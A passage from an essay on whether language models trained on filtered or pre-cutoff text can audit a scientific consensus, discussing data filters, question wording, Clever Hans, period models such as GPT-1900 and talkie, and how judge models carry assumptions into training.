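Critics of the plan argue that if the filter works, the model won't understand questions about consciousness, and if it works imperfectly, the model's answers will reflect what the filter removed and what it missed rather than the model's experience. This is less of a problem for an auditor examining the acid theory of ulcers, because people can ask it what causes ulcers without using any of the theory's terms. Questions about consciousness have no such neutral wording, or at least none that people have agreed on.

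Rathi and Radford's experiments support the worry about borders. They tested whether a simple classifier could tell medical text from other text using a filtered model's internal activity. It did almost as well as it did with an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. It did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models were separating the kinds of text they had trained on from the kinds they had not. If so, a model trained without text about consciousness might react distinctively to the subject simply because it is unfamiliar, and a hopeful researcher could mistake that for a sign of inner life.

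A smaller version is under way. The researcher running it has trained models of about 3 billion parameters and plans to finish with models of about 8 billion. He has spent much of his time on the filter because he doesn't want someone to search the data after a positive result and find obvious discussions of consciousness that he missed. He plans to avoid the vocabulary problem by probing for intuitions people typically have about their own experience, such as the feeling that one can't doubt having it. He has promised results, but none appear to be public yet.

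### A rule that needs hindsight

Removing everything written after a certain date avoids these judgements in pretraining, if the documents carry reliable dates. The method is harder to apply to instruction tuning, because researchers usually take the example requests and responses from recent collections, and the text of a recent spelling exercise doesn't show whether someone could have written it in 1999.

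He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, wanted models that could forecast share prices without having read about the future, so they asked GPT-4.1 to judge each instruction-tuning example. They told it to reject any example that referred to something new since 1999, or to something older that became important only after 1999, and to reject when in doubt. They kept only the examples that GPT-4.1 accepted with full confidence, about 425,000 in all.

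Nobody in 1999 could have applied the second part of that rule, because it requires knowing which obscure subjects would turn out to matter. With our team's cutoff of 1980, it would remove subjects that existed before 1980 but became important only afterwards. Stomach bacteria fit that description, because microscopists had known of them for a century before Marshall and Warren showed that they mattered. The rule would delete these clues, which a good auditor might have used, because they turned out to be right.

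For the forecasting models, it was better to remove too much than too little, because He and colleagues wanted a cautious lower limit on how well a model can predict returns. They applied the rule only to the instruction examples and filtered the pretraining text by date. A designer who audits a live consensus can't filter by hindsight, because she doesn't know which obscure subjects will matter in forty years. But a hindsight rule could make a good method fail a historical trial, in which researchers train a model on old text to see whether it finds an error that we now know about.

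The validation that He and colleagues ran would not reveal whether the filter had removed text that should have stayed. They gave each model a list of American presidents and checked whether it could supply the next one. No model correctly named the winner of an election after its own cutoff, which is reassuring about leaks. Finding wrongly removed text takes a different test, and designers have less reason to think of it because they would be embarrassed by a leak but wouldn't notice a missing document.

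### Filters that mistake disagreement for bad work

He and his colleagues also instructed GPT-4.1 to reject low-quality conversations. Nearly everyone who trains a language model filters for quality in some way, because much of the internet is junk. But judging quality usually means comparing a text with texts that people already approve of.

In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues studied the quality filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which favoured web pages resembling sources such as Wikipedia and books. They ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas, and its scores didn't correlate with whether news was factual or literature had won acclaim. Such a filter measures how closely a text resembles a certain group's writing.

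Nobody seems to have measured whether quality filters remove scientific dissent in particular, so extending the school newspaper example to ulcer research is a guess. It is a plausible one, because reviewers doubted Marshall and Warren's paper, and a filter trained to give high scores to writing that resembles respected gastroenterology might have given it a low score too.

Data labelling offers better evidence. Researchers often pay online workers, called annotators, to sort or rate text, and some click through without reading. To catch them, researchers commonly score each annotator by how well their answers fit everyone else's and drop the lowest scorers. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) states that such a filter is meant to catch workers who disagree constantly, not to penalise disagreement with the majority.

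Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three filters like this on two datasets where the careless workers, or spammers, were already known. In one, 123 people had judged whether conversations were harmful, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers had answered questions about their jobs, and 40 were spammers. All three filters often removed honest people with unusual opinions. On the job survey, none identified spammers more accurately than assuming there weren't any. Removing fewer than 5% of the annotators did little harm, but beyond that the average answer drifted away from what the honest annotators had said.

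The filters failed partly because they wrongly assumed that spammers answer at random. Most of the spammers looked just like everyone else, and the few who stood out tended to keep giving the same answer. A worker who always clicks the most popular answer agrees with the majority very often and so looks reliable, while a thoughtful dissenter seems to be answering at random.

Two datasets are not many, although Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 and found no others that were both available and suitable. Both also asked for opinions, whereas whether a paper asserts the acid theory is more a matter of fact. Still, an audit team could easily have the same problem. Suppose it hires ten annotators to decide which documents assume the acid theory, and one of them, a bacteriologist, keeps marking anatomy textbooks because they take a sterile stomach for granted. The other nine see nothing wrong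 with the textbooks. A standard reliability score would rank the bacteriologist last, and the team would drop the only person who had noticed what the filter was missing.

### Rebuilding the theory from what is left

Even a filter that removes every statement of a theory may leave enough for a model to work it out. The clearest evidence comes from studies of grammar that use a method called Filtered Corpus Training. Researchers delete every sentence that contains a chosen construction, train a new model on the rest, and test whether it still assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applied this to a wide range of constructions and found that removing them usually reduced accuracy only slightly, because the models had learned the rules from other sentences.

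Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for those other sentences in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* They trained small models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied fifteen constructions. For each, they used sentence pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". They estimated how strongly every training sentence pushed the model towards preferring the correct version. After setting aside the sentences that contained the construction, they took the 60,000 with the most influence, about 2.5% of the total.

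For the median construction, deleting these sentences and retraining lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The influential sentences did not share much more vocabulary with the test sentences than random ones did, but they did share parts of their structure, and met at least some of the conditions in the filter's definition 4.7 times as often. A designer who searches for leftover traces of a theory by its vocabulary might therefore miss most of them.

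Grammar may be unusually easy to rebuild, since every sentence contains some grammar. Dai and colleagues cite other studies in which models failed to generalise to constructions they had not seen. In their own experiment, the biggest losses came from constructions the models had never learned well.

A model can also piece together a fact that its training data never states. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave language models further training on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The models could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, although none of those training examples had named it. Their earlier training had already covered Paris, so they only had to recognise it. An auditor that had never read the acid theory would have to work it out from scratch, which is harder.

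Rathi and Radford's results are evidence that a model does not automatically reconstruct what a filter removes. Their largest filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so any traces of medicine left in the text were not enough for the models to answer them. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, within the range they tested. They warn that this might reverse, because a much more capable model could learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English pages in 2019, had already learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

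A model could probably infer the acid theory more easily than most medical facts, but less easily than grammar. It can't deduce the cause of botulism from general knowledge, because nothing in that knowledge points to the particular bacterium responsible. The acid theory is a simple idea that left traces in many places. Surgeons cut the nerve that controls acid secretion, and pharmacists sold antacids to ulcer patients. A bright reader who knew only those two facts would guess that doctors blamed ulcers on acid.

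The value of such a guess depends on what the auditor based it on. If it reached the acid theory from measurements of acid and tissue damage, it did some independent work, although with data that the doctors chose to collect. If it inferred the theory from what doctors prescribe, it has only discovered what doctors think. Surgeons would have been cutting that nerve whether or not acid was the main cause, so an auditor reasoning from treatments would agree with the doctors even if they were wrong. Both routes lead to the same answer, and the auditor's written explanation may not reveal which one it took. Li and colleagues found almost no trace of forbidden knowledge in the reasoning of models that were plainly using it.

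Reconstructing the consensus weakens the evidence from an auditor's agreement but not from its disagreement. Suppose the invented auditor from earlier, which is right 90% of the time, always has the true answer in its frame (λ = 0), but in 40% of audits it reconstructs the consensus from traces and endorses it whether or not it is true. It will then agree with a true consensus 94% of the time and with a false one 46% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of agreement falls from 9 to about 2. The ratio for disagreement stays at 9, because the auditor disagrees only when it is not repeating a reconstructed consensus.

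The designer could also try to remove the traces. In the grammar experiments, this did little collateral damage: deleting the sentences that supported one construction lowered performance on that construction by a median of 11.4 points and on other constructions by only 0.3. But Dai and colleagues could find those sentences because they had hundreds of test pairs showing what to look for. Someone removing traces of the acid theory would have to write similar tests for everything the theory involves, including the parts that its holders have never thought of as a theory.

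A broad filter can also leave too little for the auditor to learn from. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) used deliberately broad rules to strip two constructions from a training corpus, even though the rules would also remove some sentences without those constructions. They removed only 0.22% and 0.067% of the sentences, so the extra removals hardly mattered. A designer who removed every mention of acid, antacids, vagotomy and stomach secretion from the ulcer literature of 1980 would have very little left, and the auditor would know almost nothing about the disease it was supposed to explain.

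## How the wording of the question limits the answers

The filter limits what the auditor can know about ulcers, and the wording of the question further limits its answers. If a team removed every statement of the acid theory and then asked "Which disturbance of acid secretion causes ulcers?", the question would reintroduce the theory by assuming that such a disturbance is the cause.

Few teams would be careless enough to state an assumption outright in a question, but the question can still convey it by taking something for granted, implying a comparison, or offering a list of answers to choose from.

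### What a question takes for granted

The question about acid secretion presupposes that some disturbance of acid secretion causes ulcers. If none does, every direct answer is false, including "too much acid" and "acid at the wrong time of night". The only correct reply is then to reject the question, and an auditor that doesn't do so cannot reach the truth, however good its library is.

In the ulcer case, the assumption is harder to spot because it was partly true. The infection does some of its damage through extra acid, so an auditor that answered "excessive secretion" would have been correct but incomplete. The doctors would have kept reducing acid, and the ulcers would have kept coming back. A question can therefore mislead without assuming anything false if its wording stops the inquiry one step before the cause that matters for treatment.

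"What causes ulcers?" presupposes much less, only that ulcers have a cause, although it also suggests that they all have the same one. Drugs such as aspirin cause ulcers in some patients who have no infection, so an auditor looking for one cause that fits every patient could reject infection as a cause.

### Why this rather than that

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question is incomplete until we know which comparison the questioner has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why Adam ate it rather than Eve, why he ate the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. "He was hungry" answers only the last.

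Van Fraassen described a why-question as having three parts:

- the topic P, which is the statement to explain;
- the contrast class X, which is a set of alternatives that includes P;
- the relevance relation R, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". The question presupposes that P is true, that the other members of X are false, and that at least one true statement A is relevant in the sense fixed by R.

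Suppose a woman has an ulcer and her husband doesn't, though both carry *Helicobacter pylori*. If we ask why she has an ulcer and he doesn't, the answer can't be the infection, because they both have it. Perhaps she smokes, or secretes more acid. But if we compare her with a woman who has never been infected, the answer may well be the bacterium. The first comparison, which a patient naturally makes when she asks "why me?", would lead even an excellent investigator away from the bacterium, because most people who carry it never develop an ulcer.

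Both answers can be true. The contrast class affects which of several true causes the auditor mentions. Van Fraassen discussed a similar example. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a brain disease, but most of them never do, so whether syphilis explains a man's paresis depends on whom we compare him with.

The relevance relation is even easier to overlook, because the wording of a question may not show it. When asking why someone has an ulcer, a physiologist expects to hear about the stomach, while a doctor who believes in the "ulcer personality" expects to hear about the patient's marriage. Both might type the same question, and the auditor would have to guess which kind of answer they wanted from the text it has read and the examples it was trained on.

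### The list of answers

Survey researchers have measured how offering a list of answers changes people's responses. In experiments published around 1980, the American sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 60% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but fewer than 5% gave an answer of that kind without the list. Neither figure is the true one, because the list reminds people of answers they hadn't thought of and also shows them what sort of answer the researcher expects.

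A list of possible causes written by gastroenterologists in 1980 might offer stronger stomach contents or a weaker lining, following the division in the old *Lancet* editorial, and leave out infection. Adding "infection" would not make the list neutral, because the auditor would infer that somebody took the idea seriously, and in 1980 hardly any specialist did. Without a list, the auditor would still have some guidance, because it would probably draw on the causes discussed in its textbooks, few of which mention bacteria.

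The three questions below differ in how much room they leave for the right answer.

| Question | What it takes for granted | Comparison it suggests | Room for infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which disturbance of acid secretion causes ulcers? | Some disturbance of acid secretion causes them | Abnormal secretion with normal secretion | Only as the reason for the disturbance |
| What causes ulcers? | Ulcers have a cause, probably the same one | Left to the auditor | Yes, if the remaining text makes it thinkable |
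| What do these patients have in common? | They share something besides their ulcers | These patients with everyone the team left out | Yes, if somebody has looked for bacteria |

The third question still limits the answers, although it looks the most neutral because it doesn't mention causes. The patients have many things in common with everyone else, so a shared feature is useful only if the auditor knows that other people lack it. The question also favours features that every patient shares. That would have worked for the patients with duodenal ulcers in 1982, all of whom carried the bacterium, but less well for a group that included people with ulcers from aspirin. And the auditor could report only what somebody had measured, which in most hospitals was acid.

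### What the commission asked about Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin seemed able to do arithmetic. Its owner, a retired mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught it for years with wooden pins and a counting frame, and it answered questions by tapping a hoof. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports the investigation that explained how the horse got its answers. A commission of experts claimed much less about the horse than it does in a popular version of the story, in which the commission declared that the horse could think and a clever young psychologist proved the experts wrong.

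Thirteen men signed the Hans Commission's report of 12 September 1904, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They wanted to find out whether the horse's performance involved tricks, which they defined as "intentional influence or aid, on the part of the questioner". Stumpf later explained that they saw themselves as a court of honour for von Osten and Schillings, whom people had accused of fraud. They found no tricks and recommended a serious investigation, but took no position on whether Hans could think.

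They also wrote that unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar" were excluded, though they had not set out to decide this. As Stumpf reconstructed their reasoning, the circus manager knew the signals trainers use and would have noticed one whether or not anybody meant to give it. This left room for unfamiliar unintentional signs, and Stumpf had an involuntary whisper in mind. He did not expect a movement, because he couldn't believe that a horse would see one that the circus manager had missed. The report's wording supports Stumpf's account, although he had signed the report and was defending it.

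Many readers nevertheless concluded that the commission had certified a thinking horse. They had apparently considered only two answers, fraud and thought, and the commission had ruled out fraud.

The commission had also seen evidence that Hans might not be able to calculate. In five of its tests, Schillings gave Hans a number while von Osten was out of earshot, and von Osten then came back and told the horse to do a calculation with it. Hans nearly always just repeated the number. A partial excuse in the record is that Schillings had told Hans to "repeat" the number in the first two tests. The commission wanted to establish that there were no deliberate tricks, and these failures did not suggest any. If the members had been asking whether Hans could calculate, they would have had good reason to run many more tests like these.

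That autumn Stumpf and his colleagues asked instead how the horse did it. Pfungst, who ran the experiments, showed Hans written numbers that nobody else could see, and 8% of the answers were right. When the questioner knew the number, 98% were right. In another series, two men each whispered a number to Hans and asked for the sum. He got 29 of 31 right when the men knew the answer and 3 of 31 when they didn't. Large blinders that hid the questioner reduced correct answers from 89% to 6%.

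After that, Pfungst spotted the signals. People bent forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they were waiting for, they raised their heads a little, and he stopped. They made these movements without knowing it, and at first so did Pfungst.

Von Osten had a theory that Hans could hear questions spoken only in the mind. He tested it by blocking the sound with ear-muffs or a placard. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten believed he had blocked the sound, and all 28 right when he believed it was getting through. Pfungst repeated these tests and found that Hans sometimes answered correctly when he supposedly could not hear, and did just as well when nobody asked the question, even silently. Von Osten had apparently been signalling whatever result his theory predicted, which is why the horse's answers confirmed it.

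An AI auditor can pick up the designer's expectations from the wording of a question, because language models learn from text in which the phrasing of a question often shows what answer people expect. A search for deliberate hints would miss such cues. The commission that investigated Clever Hans used thirteen observers, some assigned to particular parts of von Osten's body, and found no deliberate hints. Pfungst later found that the horse was responding to questioners' head movements, partly by comparing questioners who knew the answer with questioners who didn't. That comparison is harder in an audit because nobody knows the answer for certain, but a team could still ask someone who has never heard of the consensus to write the question.

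### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla's experiment with GPT-1900 shows how much a question can contribute to a discovery. Hla trained this model of about 3.3 billion parameters on roughly 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at ideas that physicists reached only later. His filter dropped whole documents if they named Einstein. This loses little genuine pre-1900 text, because a document supposedly written before 1900 that discusses Einstein almost certainly has the wrong date or a modern introduction.

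In his test prompts, Hla listed selected observations alongside the assumptions of classical physics and asked which assumption failed. He counted an answer as a success if it contained phrases that later physics proved right. Before he used modern language models in its training, GPT-1900 favoured classical concepts.

He then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The training problems presented insights as contradictions between an observation and nineteenth-century physics. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model card (a developer's description of a released model) for one resulting version, the model had to explain why its physics could not account for phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. That version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, which is probably a slight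 overestimate because he picked the point in training where the score peaked. A later version scored higher.

Hla cautions that users may have to adjust the randomness of the model's output to get good results, and should expect it to do well only on physics. The first caution matters for a test of discovery, because anyone who keeps adjusting until the answer looks good is using knowledge the model doesn't have.

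The training text also extends later than the model's name suggests. Hla offers a separate version trained only on text from before 1900, and its card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". The contradiction-trained models apparently descend from that standard base. They were also trained further on physics texts, for which *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* gives a cutoff of 1905. Max Planck proposed in December 1900 that matter emits and absorbs radiation in fixed portions of energy, so texts from the next few years could have given the model one of the ideas it was supposed to find.

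Even with perfectly clean text, the prompts would have given away part of the answer. They presupposed that one of the classical assumptions was false, which a physicist in 1900 didn't know, and they included the false one in the list.

Hla replied that rewording the prompts, or dropping the listed assumptions, gave similar answers. This counts against the idea that the model was merely choosing from a list, but somebody still chose the observations, knowing which ones had led to new physics.

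A prompt that presents Mercury's orbit as a contradiction in classical physics already assumes that the theory is at fault. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain a slight irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist, and the fault lay in Newton's theory of gravity. In 1890, nobody could have told from the two irregularities alone which one called for a new theory. If researchers replaced Mercury with Uranus in the same prompt and the model still answered that Newton's theory was wrong, they would know that it was responding to the form of the question.

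In an audit of a live consensus, the designer doesn't have this hindsight. The gastroenterologists of 1980 would have selected the observations that looked important to them, which were mostly about acid. Designers tend to leak what they believe into the question, whether it is the right answer or a mistaken consensus. A method that succeeds in a historical trial may therefore do worse in a real audit, even with the same model and kind of filter.

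### Keeping the answer out of the question

*AInstein* (2025) is a test designed to remove the answer from the question automatically. One language model reads the abstract of a published paper and writes a problem statement that should be faithful to the original challenge but omit details of the solution. Other models then try to solve the problem, and their solutions are compared with the published approach to judge whether they have rediscovered it.

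This removes the obvious giveaways, but the model writes the question with the answer in its input and selects which difficulties to mention. For example, it might summarise Marshall and Warren's 1984 paper as "Find an overlooked factor in the stomach lining that would explain why ulcers return after treatment." That sentence doesn't mention bacteria, but the solver learns from it where to look, that people have overlooked something, and which clue to start from.

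The Einstein Test, proposed in May 2026, addresses the same problem. A committee would choose a past breakthrough, give an AI system only the knowledge that predates it, and ask the system to solve the problem that led to the breakthrough. The testers would have to word the initial guidance carefully to avoid an inadvertent "guiding hand", such as highlighting facts whose importance became clear only later.

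The warning is sound but hard to heed, as the proposal's own example shows. To test for special relativity, it suggests asking the system to explain time dilation or the behaviour of light. Time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, is a consequence of special relativity. Before 1905, physicists such as Lorentz and Poincaré used a different time variable for moving systems but did not treat it as the real time. A system asked to "explain time dilation" would learn from the question that the effect is real, which was much of what Einstein had to work out.

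The proposal does let the system work around a poor question by requesting experiments. A team of experts would supply the results if the data existed or the experiment had been possible at the time. If the technology for an experiment did not exist, the system could design its own approach, and the experts would have to get it carried out. An auditor studying ulcers in 1980 could have requested silver-stained biopsies from a hundred patients. These would have helped more than any rewording of the question, because nobody had collected the evidence the auditor needed.

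People would still run the experiments, though. If the auditor had asked for cultures, the laboratory would probably have discarded them too early, as it usually did.

### Who forms the premises

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) argues that arriving at the right premises is the hardest part of a discovery. Zahavy asks whether a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity, and concludes that today's models could not. If Zahavy is right about premises, a question that supplies them leaves only the easier parts of the discovery to whoever answers it.

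He distinguishes deduction, which works out what follows from premises, from induction, which generalises from data, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, including the equivalence principle, which states that the effects of gravity and uniform acceleration are locally indistinguishable. But someone would need to give the model that principle as an input.

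Zahavy argues that data alone would not have prompted a model to look beyond Newton's theory, because the theory was extremely accurate and astronomers attributed its one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to an imaginary planet, Vulcan. A model might notice that Newton's theory clashed with the physics of light, but finding the premise that resolves the clash is harder. Einstein found it by imagining how it would feel to fall, and Zahavy thinks a system that only manipulates text cannot do the same.

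His argument rests on one historical case and no experiments, and his claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the step goes too far. There is now some evidence that models can choose premises in simpler settings. In *Unsatz*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) gave AI agents 80 simulated systems to explain without telling them the form of the answer. In one, an agent could measure two animal populations and had to work out that they competed only through two hidden resources. The agents ran experiments within a limited budget and wrote equations, and software then fitted the numbers in them. An agent passed only if its equations predicted the results of experiments it had never seen.

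Nine language models solved between 21% and 60% of the systems. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 48, many of which required it to decide how many hidden quantities there were. That involves proposing premises that nobody had put in the prompt, though it is a much smaller step than inventing general relativity.

In most of the failed investigations (268 of 490), the agent had already bought enough data for the correct equations to pass if the software had fitted them. Better data also rarely made wrong equations pass. When Ji and colleagues fitted the other agents' failed equations to the experiments GPT-6 Astra had used to solve the same systems, only 11 of 197 passed. So the right to request experiments may not help an auditor much if it has the wrong idea of what to look for.

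Ji and colleagues generated every system in the same modelling language that the agents used for their answers. The agents could therefore always express the true answer, so the exclusion probability λ was zero by design. An auditor doesn't have this advantage, because a designer who holds a mistaken consensus can't guarantee that the true answer will be expressible.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether a theory from one system helps with another. Agents that started with a correct theory of a related system solved the new system in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without such a theory. On control systems that lacked the shared mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. Inherited assumptions can therefore help when they fit. The experiment can't show how much harm they do when they don't fit, because agents failed almost every attempt on the control systems with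 or without a theory.

Designers therefore face a trade-off between a narrow question, which is easier to answer but may exclude the truth, and an open one, which is harder. Suppose the invented auditor from earlier gets a narrow question right 90% of the time when the true answer is available, but λ is 0.5. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, and its disagreement a ratio of 5. With an open question, suppose λ falls to 0.05 but that accuracy also falls, to 70%. Both ratios are then about 2.2, so the open question makes agreement slightly more informative and disagreement much less informative.

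Like the earlier table, this calculation assumes that the auditor endorses a false consensus whenever it is wrong about one, which is probably too pessimistic for an open question. If only a third of the auditor's own errors matched the consensus, the ratio for agreement would rise to about 5.4. An open question is therefore most useful when the auditor can be wrong in many ways and the remaining text doesn't steer it towards the consensus.

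*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tested whether a language model could also choose the question. It restricted the evidence in astronomy to before a cutoff date and checked whether later research took up the proposed questions. Simply prompting a language model did not reliably find worthwhile problems. A program with no language model did better. It searched the literature for structural tensions, such as a claim with a counter-claim, a result that depends on one method, or a premise that nobody has tested. The comparison covered only one prompting strategy, one family of models and one field, so it is weak evidence about what models could do with better instructions.

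A search like this might have flagged Palmer's study in 1980, because his result depended on one stain. It would have been less likely to flag the assumption that the stomach is sterile, because the program can only index premises that authors write down.

### The words before the question

The instructions before a question can affect the answer more than the question itself. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) found an extreme case of this in chatbots' claims about their own experience. The researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ended every conversation with the same question, which asked "what, if anything, is the direct subjective experience?" at that point in the interaction. The words "if anything" leave open whether there is one. The researchers chose this wording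 because companies train most leading models to deny being conscious, and a direct question tends to trigger that denial.

The conversations differed in what came before the question. In one condition, the researchers told the model to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input, without mentioning consciousness. In the second, the model wrote about the history of the Roman empire, and in the third, it generated ideas about consciousness as a concept. In the fourth, it received the question with nothing before it. The researchers ran each model 50 times per condition, and a judge model classified whether each answer reported an experience, using only the final question and answer.

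Six of the models reported an experience in 0% to 2% of conversations in the last three conditions, and in 66% to 100% after the instruction to focus on focus. GPT-4o, for example, went from 0% to 100%. Rephrasing the instruction made little difference.

The seventh model, Claude 4 Opus, reported experience in every conversation without a preamble and in 82% of those that began with Rome, but in only 22% of those that began with ideas about consciousness. Berg and colleagues think that naming consciousness triggered disclaimers the model had learned in training. Naming the subject clearly lowered the rate only for this model, but the other six were already at or near zero without a preamble, so their rates could hardly fall.

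Berg and colleagues attribute the high rates to self-referential processing, which several theories of consciousness treat as important. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written a page of meditative prose about attention will continue in that style when asked about experience. Berg and colleagues argue against role-play, partly because another model, Llama 3.3 70B, claimed consciousness more often when they suppressed internal features linked to role-play and deception. They accept that the models could still be imitating human descriptions of experience without treating the imitation as role-play.

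On either explanation, a researcher who tried only one preamble would have confidently reported that GPT-4o always claims to have experiences, or that it never does. Without a preamble, the test still would not have been neutral, because the answer would have depended on the company's training. Researchers who train a model without text about consciousness would avoid much of that training, but they would still have to decide what to tell the model before asking about its experience.

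## How training the auditor to answer, and grading it, brings assumptions back

Even with a careful filter and a well-worded question, the gastroenterologists of 1980 would still have to train their model to answer questions, because pretraining only teaches it to continue text. They would need examples of good answers, or someone to judge which of the model's own answers are better. Gastroenterologists, or models trained on ordinary medical text, would provide the examples or judgments, and these could carry their assumptions into the model because the filter covers only the pretraining text.

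Builders of time-cutoff models, who want to keep later knowledge out, have the same difficulty as an audit team that wants to keep a consensus out. In both cases, the teacher knows something the model is not supposed to learn.

### A chatbot that stops in 1930

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the largest model of this kind that they knew of (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Ready-made instruction-tuning data would have introduced modern knowledge and modern conventions for how a chatbot behaves, so they built their own training in three stages.

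1. They made requests and responses out of old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, and trained the model on them.

2. They generated new prompts, which asked talkie to summarise a document, for example, or to answer a direct question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, judged talkie's responses, and the training made the preferred ones more likely. On prompts kept aside for testing, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

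3. They had a larger Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, hold conversations with talkie, and trained talkie on a selection of them to smooth out its remaining rough edges.

Claude Sonnet both steered talkie's training and gave the ratings, so the rise from 2.0 to 3.4 partly measures how well talkie learned to satisfy that one judge. Talkie probably did get better at following instructions, but a different grader might have reported a smaller gain.

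Levine and colleagues say that feedback from an AI "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". A smaller, earlier version spoke in listicles, the lists of short points common on the web, after this kind of training. The software developer Simon Willison, writing about talkie, counts both help from modern models in fine-tuning and recent text that slips into the training data as sources of contamination.

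Modern models can also affect the text before any training starts. Levine and colleagues found that the most accurate AI systems for transcribing scanned pages of old books tend to insert modern facts. Conventional software doesn't do this, but it makes so many errors that a model trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The ulcer team would face the same choice for its older journals, and an AI transcriber trained on texts that taught the acid theory might "correct" a smudged word to fit it.

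### A change of style or a change of judgement

The listicles are evidence that training with a modern judge can change how a period model writes. Nobody seems to have tested whether this training also changes the model's conclusions. Talkie's answers may still express 1930 opinions, only in a 2026 format, which an audit team could accept.

An example with invented numbers shows how a judge could change the conclusions as well. After pretraining, the ulcer auditor blames infection in 20% of its answers and acid in 80%. During training it writes two answers at a time, the judge picks one, and the auditor learns to answer in the proportions that the judge picked. If the two answers differ, the judge picks the acid answer 60% of the time. After one round, the share of answers blaming infection is

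0.2² + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.168

After five rounds, the share of answers that name infection is about 8%. A judge that always preferred acid would reduce it to 4% in a single round. The share falls even without a rule against infection if the judge rates acid answers as slightly better explained, as a reader who knows the acid theory probably would.

Real training usually limits how far the model can move from its starting point, and few teams would include the audit question among the training prompts. Talkie's prompts covered general tasks like summarising. A bias on the ulcer question would therefore have to carry over from other medical questions, and how much would carry over is unknown.

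Ordinary chatbots provide some evidence that feedback can affect more than the format of a model's answers. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans. Models that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off people than earlier models did. The models also differed in other ways, and giving a political opinion is a different task from making a diagnosis, but if feedback can shift a model's opinions, it can probably shift its diagnoses too.

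There is also evidence that tuning matters less than pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied the origin of models' cognitive biases, systematic errors in decision-making like those psychologists find in people, by swapping instruction-tuning data between models. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their tuning data. If this holds for an auditor, the team should worry less about the example answers and more about the remaining pretraining text, which includes Palmer's study and the textbooks on the sterile stomach. But the experiment didn't test training with a judge.

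Which way a judge influences the model depends on what the judge believes. In a historical trial, a modern judge would know about *Helicobacter pylori* and might nudge the model towards the right answer, as a question written with hindsight can. A judge in a real audit would know only the consensus and might nudge the model towards that.

Training on old manuals keeps out modern knowledge, but it would not keep out the consensus of 1980, because the manuals of 1980 contain it. Even if the team deleted every entry on ulcers, the remaining entries could still teach the auditor to write like a reference book, in which each disease gets a short, confident explanation and the cause is rarely described as unknown.

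Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their own period models as judges, which would remove modern influence from this stage. An audit team could use a judge trained only on the filtered library. That judge would not have learned the acid theory, but it would have been trained on the same textbooks as the auditor. It might reject an answer about bacteria because those textbooks describe the stomach as sterile.

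### Answers made of old words

TypewriterLM, which Luo and colleagues released in 2026, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They thought a modern model asked to imitate old prose would still choose modern words. So they required every answer in the tuning data to come from a passage of pre-1913 text and to use only words found in that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program removed any answer that broke the rule.

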